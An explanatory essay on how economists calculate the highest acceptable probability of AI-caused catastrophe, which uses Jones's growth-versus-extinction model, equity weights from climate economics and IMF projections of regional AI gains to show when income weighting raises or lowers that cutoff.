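# How the geography of AI's gains decides whether equity weighting raises or lowers acceptable catastrophe risk

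## How economists calculate an acceptable risk from AI, and what equity weights are

Advanced artificial intelligence could make the world much richer, but it could also kill everyone. Some economists treat this as a gamble and calculate the *acceptable risk*, or *cutoff*, which is the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which AI's expected gains still outweigh the expected loss. Suppose that AI makes people in some countries permanently 12% richer, leaves incomes elsewhere unchanged, and exposes everyone in the world to the same catastrophe. If the probability of that catastrophe is above the cutoff, people would do better to refuse the gamble.

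Calculating a global cutoff requires adding up the gains and losses of people with very different incomes. In an *unweighted calculation*, a dollar counts the same in every country. The alternative is to multiply each country's gains and losses by an *equity weight*, a number that rises as income falls, on the grounds that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The models of AI risk come from macroeconomics, and most of the recent work on equity weights comes from the economics of climate change.

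### A simple model of growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out the best-known model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal of the American Economic Association as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). People in the model choose only how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. While they use it, consumption per person grows at a rate g each year. Each year of use also brings a probability δ that everyone dies, so humanity survives the whole period with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or everyone survives and consumes c = c₀e^(gT) forever, where c₀ is consumption today.

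Next the model needs a common scale for consumption and death. Economists use a utility function, u(c), which gives a number for how good a year of life is at consumption c. Jones sets the utility of death at zero. He could have picked any other number, but with death at zero a life worth having must score above zero. Expected welfare is then

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future. Neither N nor ρ affects the choice of T. The same N people enjoy the growth and run the risk, and the same future is at stake on both sides.

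Now consider a little more use of the AI. The extra growth adds g·c to consumption, and each added unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, so the benefit is g·c·u′(c). The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c). Dividing both by c·u′(c) gives Jones's rule: more AI is worth using as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

The *value-of-life ratio*, v, is the money value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It usually exceeds one because u′(c) is the worth of the last dollar a person spends, and the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, are worth much more.

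Jones takes v for the United States from the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. In an example from the IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the UN climate panel's 2001 report, each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million and on average save one life, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. The American figure is around $10 million. Jones divides it by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives about $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by consumption of about $40,000 per person gives a v of about 6.

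How fast v rises as people get richer depends on γ (gamma), the curvature of an individual's utility in consumption. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. In both cases v is 6 today, but it rises slowly when γ = 1 and quickly when γ is above 1. The rule is to stop when v reaches g/δ, so the two cases lead to very different decisions. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and finds the following.

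| Curvature γ | Annual extinction risk δ | Best period of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 years | about 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | none | unchanged | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | none | unchanged | 0 |

In the first row, v has to rise from 6 to 10 before it is optimal to stop the AI. With logarithmic utility, that takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, so it is optimal to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the same rise in v takes 57% more consumption, and the total risk is 4%. Doubling the annual risk to 2% lowers g/δ to 5, which is below the starting v of 6, so the AI should never run. Whatever the value of γ, this is true once the annual risk exceeds about 1.7% (10%/6, calculated from Jones's figures).

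These numbers are not estimates of how much risk AI justifies. Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up". To give AI the benefit of the doubt, he assumed 10% growth, compared with roughly 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. He also points out that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, and a model that counted it as worse would have lower cutoffs.

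The model also makes the simplifying assumption that nothing grows when the AI is off, which matters for anything built on it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the period of AI use. In most of its calibrations this changes the results modestly, but in one the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI is no longer worth using. The calculation should therefore count only the income that AI adds to what people would have had anyway.

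### The cutoff for a one-time gain

Jones's rule carries over to the gamble at the start of this section, where AI raises consumption once and for good and the catastrophe either happens or does not. Call the probability of catastrophe p. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) times utility at the higher consumption is at least as large as utility today. For a modest gain this comes down to a short formula:

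cutoff ≈ proportional gain in consumption / v.

With a gain of 12% and v = 6, the cutoff is about 2%. In money, 12% of $40,000 is $4,800 a year. A year of life is worth six times $40,000, or $240,000, and a 2% chance of losing it costs $4,800. Jones does not work this case himself. Solving it exactly with his utility functions gives 1.9% at γ = 1 and 1.8% at γ = 2, so the short formula is good enough for gains of this size, and curvature hardly matters. (It matters a great deal for very large gains.)

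The value of v matters more. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones keeps the $10 million value for a life but uses consumption of $56,000 per person, so an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Dividing that by 40 years gives a v of 4.5, which raises the risk cutoff for a 12% gain from 2% to 2.7%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Either risk would be too high to accept for a 12% gain under both calibrations. I would not rely heavily on that comparison, since the survey answers are guesses about an event with no precedent.

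### One representative person

Jones uses a *representative-agent model*, which treats the world as one person with average consumption. The 2025 paper states this explicitly, and the 2023 model is equivalent because its N people are identical. Where AI's gains fall cannot matter in such a model, because an extra trillion dollars of consumption raises the world average by the same amount whether people in Switzerland or Niger spend it.

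Jones reasons that because v rises with consumption, people in the poorest countries and poor people in the United States would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, and rich people would be less willing. He does not combine these differing preferences into a single decision.

Jones's utility functions can give implausible results when applied across countries. With logarithmic utility, a person with a tenth of American consumption has a v of 3.7, which is sensible. At γ = 2, the same person has a v of −0.3, meaning that the life is worse than death, and v falls below one for anyone with less than about 29% of American consumption. These figures are calculated from Jones's formula, which he fitted to American data, so they give no reason to believe that hundreds of millions of people would be better off dead. A calculation across countries therefore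 needs a separate value of v for poor countries, either based on evidence or openly assumed.

### How equity weights work

The usual case for equity weights starts from the same diminishing marginal utility. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, derive them from a utility function in which an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to a person with consumption c. (They write ε where other authors write η.) Compare that with what a dollar is worth at some reference income, and the weight follows:

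equity weight = (reference income / income)^η.

The exponent η (eta) sets how fast the weight on a dollar falls as income rises. At η = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, so the calculation is unweighted. At η = 1, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income, so equal percentage changes in income count equally. As η grows without limit, all the weight shifts to the poorest person.

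Suppose one person lives on $40,000 a year and another on $4,000, and the reference income is $40,000. A new technology brings the richer person $1,000 a year and costs the poorer one $200. Without weights, the total is a gain of $800. At η = 1, the poorer person's loss is multiplied by 10 and counts as $2,000, so the total is a loss of $1,000. At η = 0.5, the loss is multiplied by only about 3.2, and the total is a gain of about $370. The total changes from a gain to a loss at an η of about 0.7.

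The choice of reference income does not affect the cutoff for AI risk, because the cutoff is a ratio of gains to losses and a new reference income multiplies both by the same number. For the same reason, it cannot change which policies pass a test that weights both costs and benefits. In the example, a reference income of $4,000 shrinks the loss of $1,000 to $100 but does not turn it into a gain. The choice does matter when economists estimate the size of a harm. Anthoff and colleagues found that their estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide differed by two orders of magnitude depending on the region whose income they used.

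If diminishing marginal utility is the only reason for the weights, η should equal γ, and economists can try to estimate it from people's behaviour when they face risk. But γ describes how one person values her own extra consumption, while η may also express a judgement about inequality between people. Anthoff and colleagues see no logical reason why the two must match. They note that one could try to infer society's η from tax codes or foreign aid, but a tax code can be unfair, and an η inferred from an unfair one would be weak evidence for the right value. Published estimates mostly lie between 1 and 2, according to *Technological Spillovers*, another passage of the IPCC's 2001 report. The White House budget office chose 1.4 for American cost-benefit analysis in 2023, but the next administration withdrew the guidance in January 2025.

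Some economists reject equity weights. They would rather report who gains and who loses alongside an unweighted total and leave the judgement to politicians. The weights can also be misapplied, because the money values of things without a market price may already reflect people's incomes, a point Anthoff and colleagues trace to the economist James Mirrlees. For example, if an analyst uses the same value of a statistical life for everyone in the world and then applies equity weights, a poor person's life counts for more than a rich person's.

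Equity weights are easy to confuse with *prioritarian* weights, which come from moral philosophy. An equity weight corrects for the fact that a dollar buys more welfare for a poor person. After that correction, a unit of welfare counts the same whoever enjoys it. Prioritarians hold that the same gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose that the two people above have logarithmic utility and each gets 10% more consumption. Their welfare rises by the same amount, so equity weights with η = 1 value the two gains equally. A prioritarian would still favour the poorer person, by an amount that depends on the strength of the priority. If moral value rises with the logarithm of utility, for instance, and the richer person has a utility of 6 and the poorer one 3.7, the poorer person's gain counts about 1.6 times as much. An analyst who sets η above γ may be adding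 some priority of this kind without saying so.

### Where the weights came from

Weighting by income is older than climate policy, but it became prominent there through a dispute over how to value lives. In 1995 the IPCC was preparing a chapter on the social costs of global warming. Its economists valued deaths by what people would pay to avoid the risk, and people in poor countries can pay less. Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported values from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory", and at a meeting in Geneva delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary.

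The economist David Pearce, who co-wrote the chapter, refused to revise it. He said that a common value for all lives might be legitimate, but that the IPCC had not asked for one and that averaging would not change the overall conclusions much. The critics thought the choice mattered a great deal. The chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world economy, while *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean 1995) cited rival estimates of up to a quarter. Those estimates also included damages that the chapter had left out, so valuing lives equally explains only part of the gap.

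Academic economists soon responded. Azar and Sterner (1996), in *Discounting and Distributional Considerations in the Context of Global Warming*, assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost rich and poor countries alike 1.5% of their income, and added up the losses with logarithmic utility. They estimated a cost of $260 to $590 per ton of carbon, about 50 to 100 times the figure from William Nordhaus's DICE model, a leading estimate at the time. Their estimate was higher partly because they gave more weight to losses in poor countries, but also because they discounted the future far less and used a better model of the carbon cycle. A year later, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997), in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, directly addressed the complaint about valuing lives unequally. They based the aggregation of damages explicitly on welfare and let aversion to inequality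 differ from aversion to risk. Their work also supports a result that the IPCC used in 2001, that valuing every life at the same average amount is equivalent to using income weights with η = 1.

*Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, a 2024 article in *Science*, found that income weights would multiply the American government's estimate of the social cost of carbon by eight, because the effects of warming on the world's poor would count for more. When applied to AI, the weights raise the value of any gains in poor countries, but they also raise the loss there from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

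## Why the direction depends on where the gains fall

Equity weights multiply a country's gains and losses by the same factor, so they don't make the gamble better or worse for a poor country such as Niger considered alone. They only make Niger count for more relative to a rich country such as Switzerland. The global cutoff for acceptable risk therefore rises if Niger's potential gains are larger relative to its potential losses than Switzerland's are, and falls if they are smaller.

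### A country's own cutoff

To make this exact, take a country i with Nᵢ people. AI permanently raises each person's consumption by bᵢ dollars a year. A year of life there has a money value of Vᵢ dollars, and with probability p a catastrophe kills everyone. If the country counts only its own people, it expects to gain Nᵢ·bᵢ a year and to lose p·Nᵢ·Vᵢ. The gain is larger as long as p is below the country's own cutoff,

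pᵢ = bᵢ / Vᵢ = gᵢ / vᵢ,

where gᵢ is the percentage gain in consumption and vᵢ is the value-of-life ratio. This is the short formula for a one-time gain, applied to a single country. The number of people drops out, as before, and the result is again only approximate for very large gains.

In the earlier example, a 12% gain on consumption of $40,000 gave a cutoff of 2% with v = 6. If a poor country has consumption of $4,000 per person and the same v, its own cutoff is also 2%, because a 12% gain there is $480 a year and a year of life has a money value of $24,000. The rich country gains ten times as many dollars per person, but a year of life there also has ten times the money value.

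### The global cutoff is an average

Now give each country an equity weight wᵢ and add everything up. The world gains Σ wᵢNᵢbᵢ and expects to lose p·Σ wᵢNᵢVᵢ, so the global cutoff is

p* = Σ wᵢNᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢVᵢ.

By the definition of a country's own cutoff, bᵢ equals pᵢ·Vᵢ. Putting that into the numerator gives

p* = Σ (wᵢNᵢVᵢ)·pᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢVᵢ.

This is an average of the countries' own cutoffs, in which each country counts in proportion to wᵢNᵢVᵢ, the weighted money value of the lives it has at stake.

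The equity-weighted cutoff is an average of the countries' own cutoffs, so it cannot lie outside their range. If no country's cutoff exceeds 3%, no set of equity weights can make a 4% risk acceptable, and if every country would accept a 1% risk, no weights can rule it out. As before, the reference income cancels out.

With only a rich bloc and a poor bloc, the formula becomes

p* = s·p(poor) + (1 − s)·p(rich),

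where s is the poor bloc's share in the average. A higher η raises the poor bloc's weight relative to the rich bloc's, so it raises s. The global cutoff therefore rises if the poor bloc has the higher own cutoff and falls if it has the lower one. The value of η decides how far the cutoff moves, but the direction is the same for every η above zero. As η grows without limit, the global cutoff approaches the poor bloc's own.

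### Two blocs

In a stylised world where 20% of people consume 1 and the other 80% consume 0.1, the rich bloc has 71% of the world's income and the poor bloc has 29%. If v is the same everywhere, the value of a life is proportional to consumption, so each bloc counts in proportion to its income in an unweighted calculation. At η = 1, the poor bloc gets a weight of ten, which exactly offsets its tenfold lower consumption per person, so each bloc counts in proportion to its population. The unweighted cutoff is therefore the income-weighted average of the two blocs' percentage gains, divided by v, and the cutoff at η = 1 is the population-weighted average, divided by v.

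Here are the global cutoffs for three patterns of gains, with v = 6. The blocs are hypothetical, and the numbers are calculated from the formula, not taken from published estimates.

| | Unweighted | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor bloc's share in the average | 29% | 56% | 80% | 98% |
| Cutoff if the rich gain 12% and the poor 6% | 1.71% | 1.44% | 1.20% | 1.02% |
| Cutoff if the rich gain 6% and the poor 12% | 1.29% | 1.56% | 1.80% | 1.98% |
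| Cutoff if both gain 12% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The weights can change a decision. Suppose the rich gain 12%, the poor gain 6%, and the risk of catastrophe is 1.5%. The poor bloc's own cutoff is 1%, so 80% of the world's people would do better to refuse. An unweighted calculation favours the gamble because the rich bloc's larger gains dominate the sum. At η = 1, the cutoff is 1.2%, which is below the risk, so the gamble fails.

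Who gets most of the money doesn't determine the direction. When the rich gain 6% and the poor 12%, the weights raise the cutoff, even though the rich bloc still receives 56% of the extra dollars because it starts with so much more. The weights change nothing when both blocs gain 12%, although the rich then get ten times as many dollars per person.

### When the value of life falls with income

If the value-of-life ratio differs between the blocs, equal percentage gains no longer give equal cutoffs. The poor bloc has the higher own cutoff whenever

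g(poor) > [v(poor) / v(rich)] × g(rich).

The ratio in brackets is a threshold. If v is lower in the poor bloc, the threshold is below 100%, so equity weights can raise the global cutoff even when AI enriches the rich bloc faster. With logarithmic utility, v is 3.7 in the poor bloc when it is 6 in the rich bloc, so the threshold is 62%. If the rich bloc gains 12%, equity weights raise the cutoff when the poor bloc gains more than about 7.4%.

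Suppose that the rich gain 12% and the poor 8%. If v is 6 everywhere, the poor bloc's own cutoff is 1.3%, and equity weights with η = 1 lower the global cutoff from 1.8% to 1.5%. If v is instead 3.7 in the poor bloc, its own cutoff is 2.2%, and the same weights raise the global cutoff from 2.03% to 2.12%. AI widens the gap between rich and poor by the same amount in both cases.

Jones has remarked that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble on AI. He told a Stanford magazine writer that an extra thousand dollars matters much more to someone who is poor (Gilson, 2024, *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*). The same dollar gain is a larger percentage of a small income, and with logarithmic utility v is also lower for poorer people. An extra $400 a year would justify a risk of about 0.17% for someone on $40,000 and about 2.7% for someone on $4,000.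 But if AI adds nothing to incomes in a poor country, the country's own cutoff for acceptable risk is zero, however much its people would have valued the gain.

Using a lower v for poor people is also open to a moral objection. If v is 6 everywhere and η = 1, every life counts equally, because the weights exactly offset the lower money value of a poor person's life. With logarithmic utility and the same η, a year of life counts for 6 in the rich bloc but only 3.7 in the poor one. A utilitarian would reply that these numbers measure how good the years are for the people living them, and that poor people have good reason to take risks to escape poverty. People who remember the row over the IPCC's values of life may find that reply unpersuasive. Anyone who thinks all lives should count equally should keep v the same everywhere at η = 1, which puts the threshold at 100%.

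### What people pay to avoid the risk of death

The evidence on v comes from studies of the value of a statistical life. Economists summarise how this value varies with income using its *income elasticity*, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, this value is proportional to income, so v is the same everywhere. Above 1, v is lower in poor countries. When one bloc has a tenth of the other's income, the threshold is (1/10)^(elasticity − 1).

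Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled 953 estimates from 68 studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. They found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 in other countries. The second figure was not statistically different from 1, and they recommend using 1. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analyzed surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety and found elasticities of about 0.55 for affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

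Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, prefer a higher elasticity, 1.5. They reason that poor people have to spend more of their income on necessities, which leaves a smaller share for safety. In the United States, the value of a statistical life is about 160 times income per person. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is 48 times income in a country with $5,000 per person and 21 times in one with $1,000.

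The elasticity of 1.5 is an average from comparing the American value with 15 estimates from low- and middle-income countries. Another 12 estimates were dropped as implausible, including any that put the value of life at a much higher multiple of income than in the United States. Dropping those high estimates makes sense if they are errors, but it also removes the evidence for an elasticity below 1. The average is therefore weaker support for a low v in poor countries than it looks.

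The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, sets a default elasticity of 1 in its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*. It advises analysts to test 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries.

These elasticities give very different thresholds for the two blocs:

| Income elasticity | Source | Threshold | Gain the poor bloc must exceed if the rich gain 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Low end of the American estimates by Viscusi and Masterman | 316% | 38% |
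| 1.0 | Default of the OECD | 100% | 12% |
| 1.1 | Estimate by Viscusi and Masterman for other countries | 79% | 9.5% |
| 1.2 | Average implied by logarithmic utility | 62% | 7.4% |
| 1.5 | Default of Robinson and colleagues | 32% | 3.8% |

The thresholds are new calculations that assume people in both blocs have the same number of years left to live. The top row is hard to believe. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, call elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 nonsensical for populations much poorer than Americans. Viscusi and Masterman's calculations show why. With their American elasticity, a statistical life in an average low-income country would be worth $931,000, about 1,500 times annual income. That value implies that people there would give up around 15% of a year's income to reduce their risk of death by one in 10,000.

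The threshold cannot fall to zero either. Jones credits the economist Sherwin Rosen with the point that v should be at least one, because a year of life is worth at least the consumption that comes with it. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues never let the value of a statistical life fall below 20 times annual income, since an average adult probably has at least 20 years of income ahead. If v is 6 for the rich and at least 1 for the poor, the threshold is at least 17%.

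When the rich gain 12%, equity weights lower the cutoff if the poor gain less than 2%. They raise it if the poor gain more than 12% and the elasticity is at least 1. If the poor gain between 2% and 12%, the direction depends on v.

There is little evidence from poor countries or about large, shared risks, which are the cases that matter here. Outside the United States, the wage studies covered 13 countries, and only India and Pakistan were not high-income. The studies that Robinson and colleagues reviewed came from 15 countries, none of which is still low-income. Most studies also concern small risks to one person, often about one in 10,000. A 2% risk is 200 times larger, and in an AI catastrophe a person's children and neighbours would die too. People may care about that far more than the usual value of a statistical life implies.

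### More than two blocs

With many countries, the effect of the weights is

p*(weighted) − p*(unweighted) = Cov(w, p) / mean(w),

where the covariance and the mean count each country by NᵢVᵢ, the unweighted value of its lives. The covariance is positive if countries with high weights tend to have high own cutoffs. High weights go to poor countries, so equity weighting raises the global cutoff when own cutoffs tend to be higher in poorer countries, and lowers it when they tend to be higher in richer ones.

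With three blocs, η can change the direction, which it could not do with two. Suppose the poor bloc is split into two equal halves, with consumption of 0.16 and 0.04, and v stays at 6. AI raises consumption by 6% in the rich bloc, 12% in the middle bloc and 4.5% in the poorest, perhaps because the poorest people lack electricity and internet access. The blocs' own cutoffs are then 1%, 2% and 0.75%, and the unweighted global cutoff is 1.21%. At η = 1 the global cutoff rises to 1.30%, because the weights mainly shift the average from the rich bloc to the middle one. At η = 2 it falls to 1.00%, because the poorest bloc now gets most of the weight. Both values of η are within the usual range, so two economists could agree on every gain and loss and still disagree about the direction.

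This can happen only when own cutoffs neither steadily rise nor steadily fall with income. If they rise at every step down the income scale, the weights raise the global cutoff at any positive η, and if they fall at every step, the weights lower it. The same formula applies to income groups within countries, which matters if AI enriches software engineers in Bangalore and does little for farm workers in Bihar.

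### If only the gains are weighted

This assumes that the weights apply to both gains and losses. If an analyst instead applies them only to AI's economic benefits and leaves the value of lives in ordinary dollars, the global cutoff is no longer an average of national cutoffs. The reference income, which otherwise cancels out, then determines the result.

In the two-bloc example with v = 6 and η = 1, the rich bloc gains 12% and the poor bloc 6%, so the highest risks they would accept for themselves are 2% and 1%. If the analyst uses the rich bloc's income as the reference, the poor bloc's gains count ten times as much while its losses stay the same, and the cutoff rises to 4.3%, more than twice what either bloc would accept. If the analyst uses the poor bloc's income instead, the rich bloc's gains count a tenth as much and the cutoff is 0.43%, lower than either bloc's own. The choice of reference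 income alone changes the cutoff tenfold. Anthoff and colleagues found a similar sensitivity for climate damage, where analysts often weight the harm from emissions but not the cost of cutting them.

Weighting only the gains gives the correct answer in one special case, when the reference income is the world average. The cutoff is then 1.2%, the same as when both sides are weighted at η = 1, because with the same v everywhere, valuing every life at the world average is equivalent to applying income weights to lives. The OECD uses different values of life by default, but allows a single value for closely associated countries such as those of the European Union. If an analyst used a single value for the whole world and also applied equity weights to it, this double correction would lower the cutoff in the example to 0.5%.

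### A test in a climate model

No published model has applied the averaging rule to AI, but economists have tested the same logic on climate change. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) builds on RICE, William Nordhaus's regional version of DICE. RICE divides the world into 12 regions and treats everyone in a region as having the average income. Dennig and colleagues split each region into five income groups of equal size, which raised the model's global Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.55 to 0.65. They then held total damage fixed and varied only who suffers it.

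They illustrate the variation with two equally large groups, one earning $4,000 a year per person and the other $40,000, in an economy that loses 5% of its income:

| Distribution of damage | Loss of the poorer person | Loss of the richer person |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) |
| Equal in dollars | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) |

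The total is $2,200 in every row. Dennig and colleagues used η = 2, so a dollar counts 100 times as much for the poorer person. With those weights, the damage in the middle row is about five times as bad as in the top row, and the damage in the bottom row about nine times as bad. (This is a rough calculation with fixed weights. It understates the harm from losing half of one's income, because each lost dollar matters more than the last.)

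Dennig and colleagues assumed that each income group within a region pays for emissions cuts in proportion to its income. When climate damage is also proportional to income, equity weights within a region raise the costs and benefits of climate policy by the same factor. The weights should therefore have little effect on how much climate policy is worthwhile, just as they have no effect on the AI cutoff when every country has the same cutoff.

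The full model's results fit this reasoning. When damage was proportional to income, the best carbon price was close to the one in a model with no inequality within regions. When each income group in a region lost the same number of dollars, the best price was much higher. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the price rose to about the level that RICE gives with the assumptions of the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government that recommended much faster emission cuts than Nordhaus did. The Stern Review's price was high largely because it discounted the future for the passage of time at only 0.1% a year. Dennig and colleagues kept Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, so changing who suffers the damage raised the price about as much as giving future generations more weight.

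They also point out that the distribution of damage matters less as η falls, and makes no difference at η = 0. If the poor had to pay a disproportionate share of the cost of cutting emissions, the best carbon price would be lower.

Which distribution is realistic is less certain. Dennig and colleagues cite evidence that poor people probably lose a larger share of their income than rich people do, but few studies quantify this. One study of tropical storms found that a 10% higher income goes with about 4% more damage in dollars, which lies between the top two rows of the table.

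Unlike the AI gamble, their model concerns how much to cut emissions rather than whether to accept a one-time risk, and the damage takes the form of lost consumption. The model supports the logic of weighting gains and losses by where they fall, but because of these differences it provides no evidence about the size of any AI cutoff.

Dennig and colleagues also asked whether redistribution could remove the need for a higher carbon price. With damage equal in dollars, they needed a 65% flat tax on consumption in every region, with the revenue shared equally among that region's people, to bring the price back down to Nordhaus's level, even on the generous assumption that the tax would not discourage anyone from working. They then tried taxing the four richest regions and dividing the money equally among everyone in the other eight, but no such transfer was large enough to bring the price down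 that far.

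## When rich economies gain most: the IMF projections and the effect of sharing

If AI raises incomes by a larger percentage in rich countries than in poor ones, equity weights usually lower the acceptable risk, because they shift the average towards countries with less to gain. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected this pattern in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how much AI would add to GDP in eight regions over ten years. The projected percentage gain for low-income countries was about half that for the United States.

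### How the IMF economists projected the gains

The IMF projections start with total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In their formula, AI's effect on a region's productivity depends on exposure, preparedness and access.

*Exposure* is the share of workers whose jobs overlap heavily with what AI can do. It reaches 60% in advanced economies, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or do manual work. *Preparedness* is an IMF index from 0 to 1 that covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 and Nigeria 0.34. *Access* is 1 for a region that can freely obtain AI chips, data and software, and lower for a region that cannot. The formula scales up or down from a benchmark country whose gain economists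 have already estimated:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) / (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access.

The sector that includes health care, education and shops has an exposure of 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries, where preparedness averages about 0.35. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so their productivity gain is a little under a third of the American one. If export controls cut their access to 0.5, their gain falls to about a sixth of the American one.

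The size of the benchmark is much less certain. Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, using the same framework, put the gain at 6.8%. They disagree mainly about the share of tasks that firms will find it profitable to give to AI, which Acemoglu puts at about 5% and Aghion and Bunel at 30%. Cerutti and colleagues therefore ran a low case, in which American productivity rises by 1.5%, and a high case, in which it rises by 4.3%.

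They then fed these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy. In the model, firms respond to higher productivity by investing more, households decide how much to save and spend, and regions trade with each other. These were the results after ten years:

| Region | GDP gain, high case | GDP gain, low case | Own cutoff in the high case, with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% | 0.90% |
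| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.78% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% | 0.73% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.58% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.53% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.50% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.45% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.37% |

World GDP rises by nearly 4% in the high case and 1.3% in the low one. (The paper's introduction gives slightly higher American gains, 5.6% and 1.9%.) These are total gains after a decade, not additions to annual growth, and they count only what AI adds, as the cutoff formula requires. The last column is a new calculation that treats a gain in GDP as an equal gain in consumption.

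Low-income countries' GDP gain is about half the American one, although their productivity gain in the example above was less than a third of the American one. Trade is a likely reason the gap is smaller for GDP, since the model lets gains in one region spill over into others.

China ranks in the middle because it is well prepared for AI but employs many people in manufacturing, where exposure is low. Cerutti and colleagues caution that its projected gain may be too low, because AI could improve factory robots more than one would expect from the number of exposed workers.

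### Restricted access and better preparation

The table assumes that every region has unrestricted access to AI. In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halved access for low-income countries and for all emerging markets except China, as might happen if the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. GDP gains in the affected regions fell by about one percentage point on average, while gains in the advanced economies and China hardly changed. The American gain was then more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging markets lost more than low-income countries did because they were better placed to use AI.

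They also tried a scenario in which each emerging and low-income country reached the preparedness of the best performer in its group, so that Nigeria, for example, would catch up with the leading low-income country. By the formula, this raises these countries' productivity gains by roughly a fifth to a quarter. The gap between regions narrowed but remained large, and world GDP rose only slightly.

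Cerutti and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts. The model has no unemployment and uses only three broad sectors. It leaves out inequality within countries and the difficulty firms have in reorganising around a new technology.

The gap between regions also calls for caution because Cerutti and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how much less a poorly prepared country gains from AI. Their formula makes the gain proportional to preparedness, so a country with half the score gets half the benefit, other things equal. If people in Nigeria can get most of the benefit through a cheap phone, the formula understates Nigeria's gain.

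The overall size of the gains is uncertain too. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a White House report whose estimates of AI's effect on world GDP run from 1% to 45%. The IMF's high case is near the bottom of that range. Doubling every region's gain would roughly double every cutoff, but equity weights would still lower the global cutoff.

### Evidence from actual growth

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, provides some evidence on the pattern. The paper studied the growth of 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023, when the use of generative AI took off. It tested whether industries with high exposure to AI, such as finance and education, outgrew industries like farming and construction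 by a wider margin in countries that were better prepared for AI.

When preparedness was one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between a highly exposed industry and a barely exposed one was about two percentage points wider. The result held when Gambacorta and colleagues controlled for the number of industrial robots.

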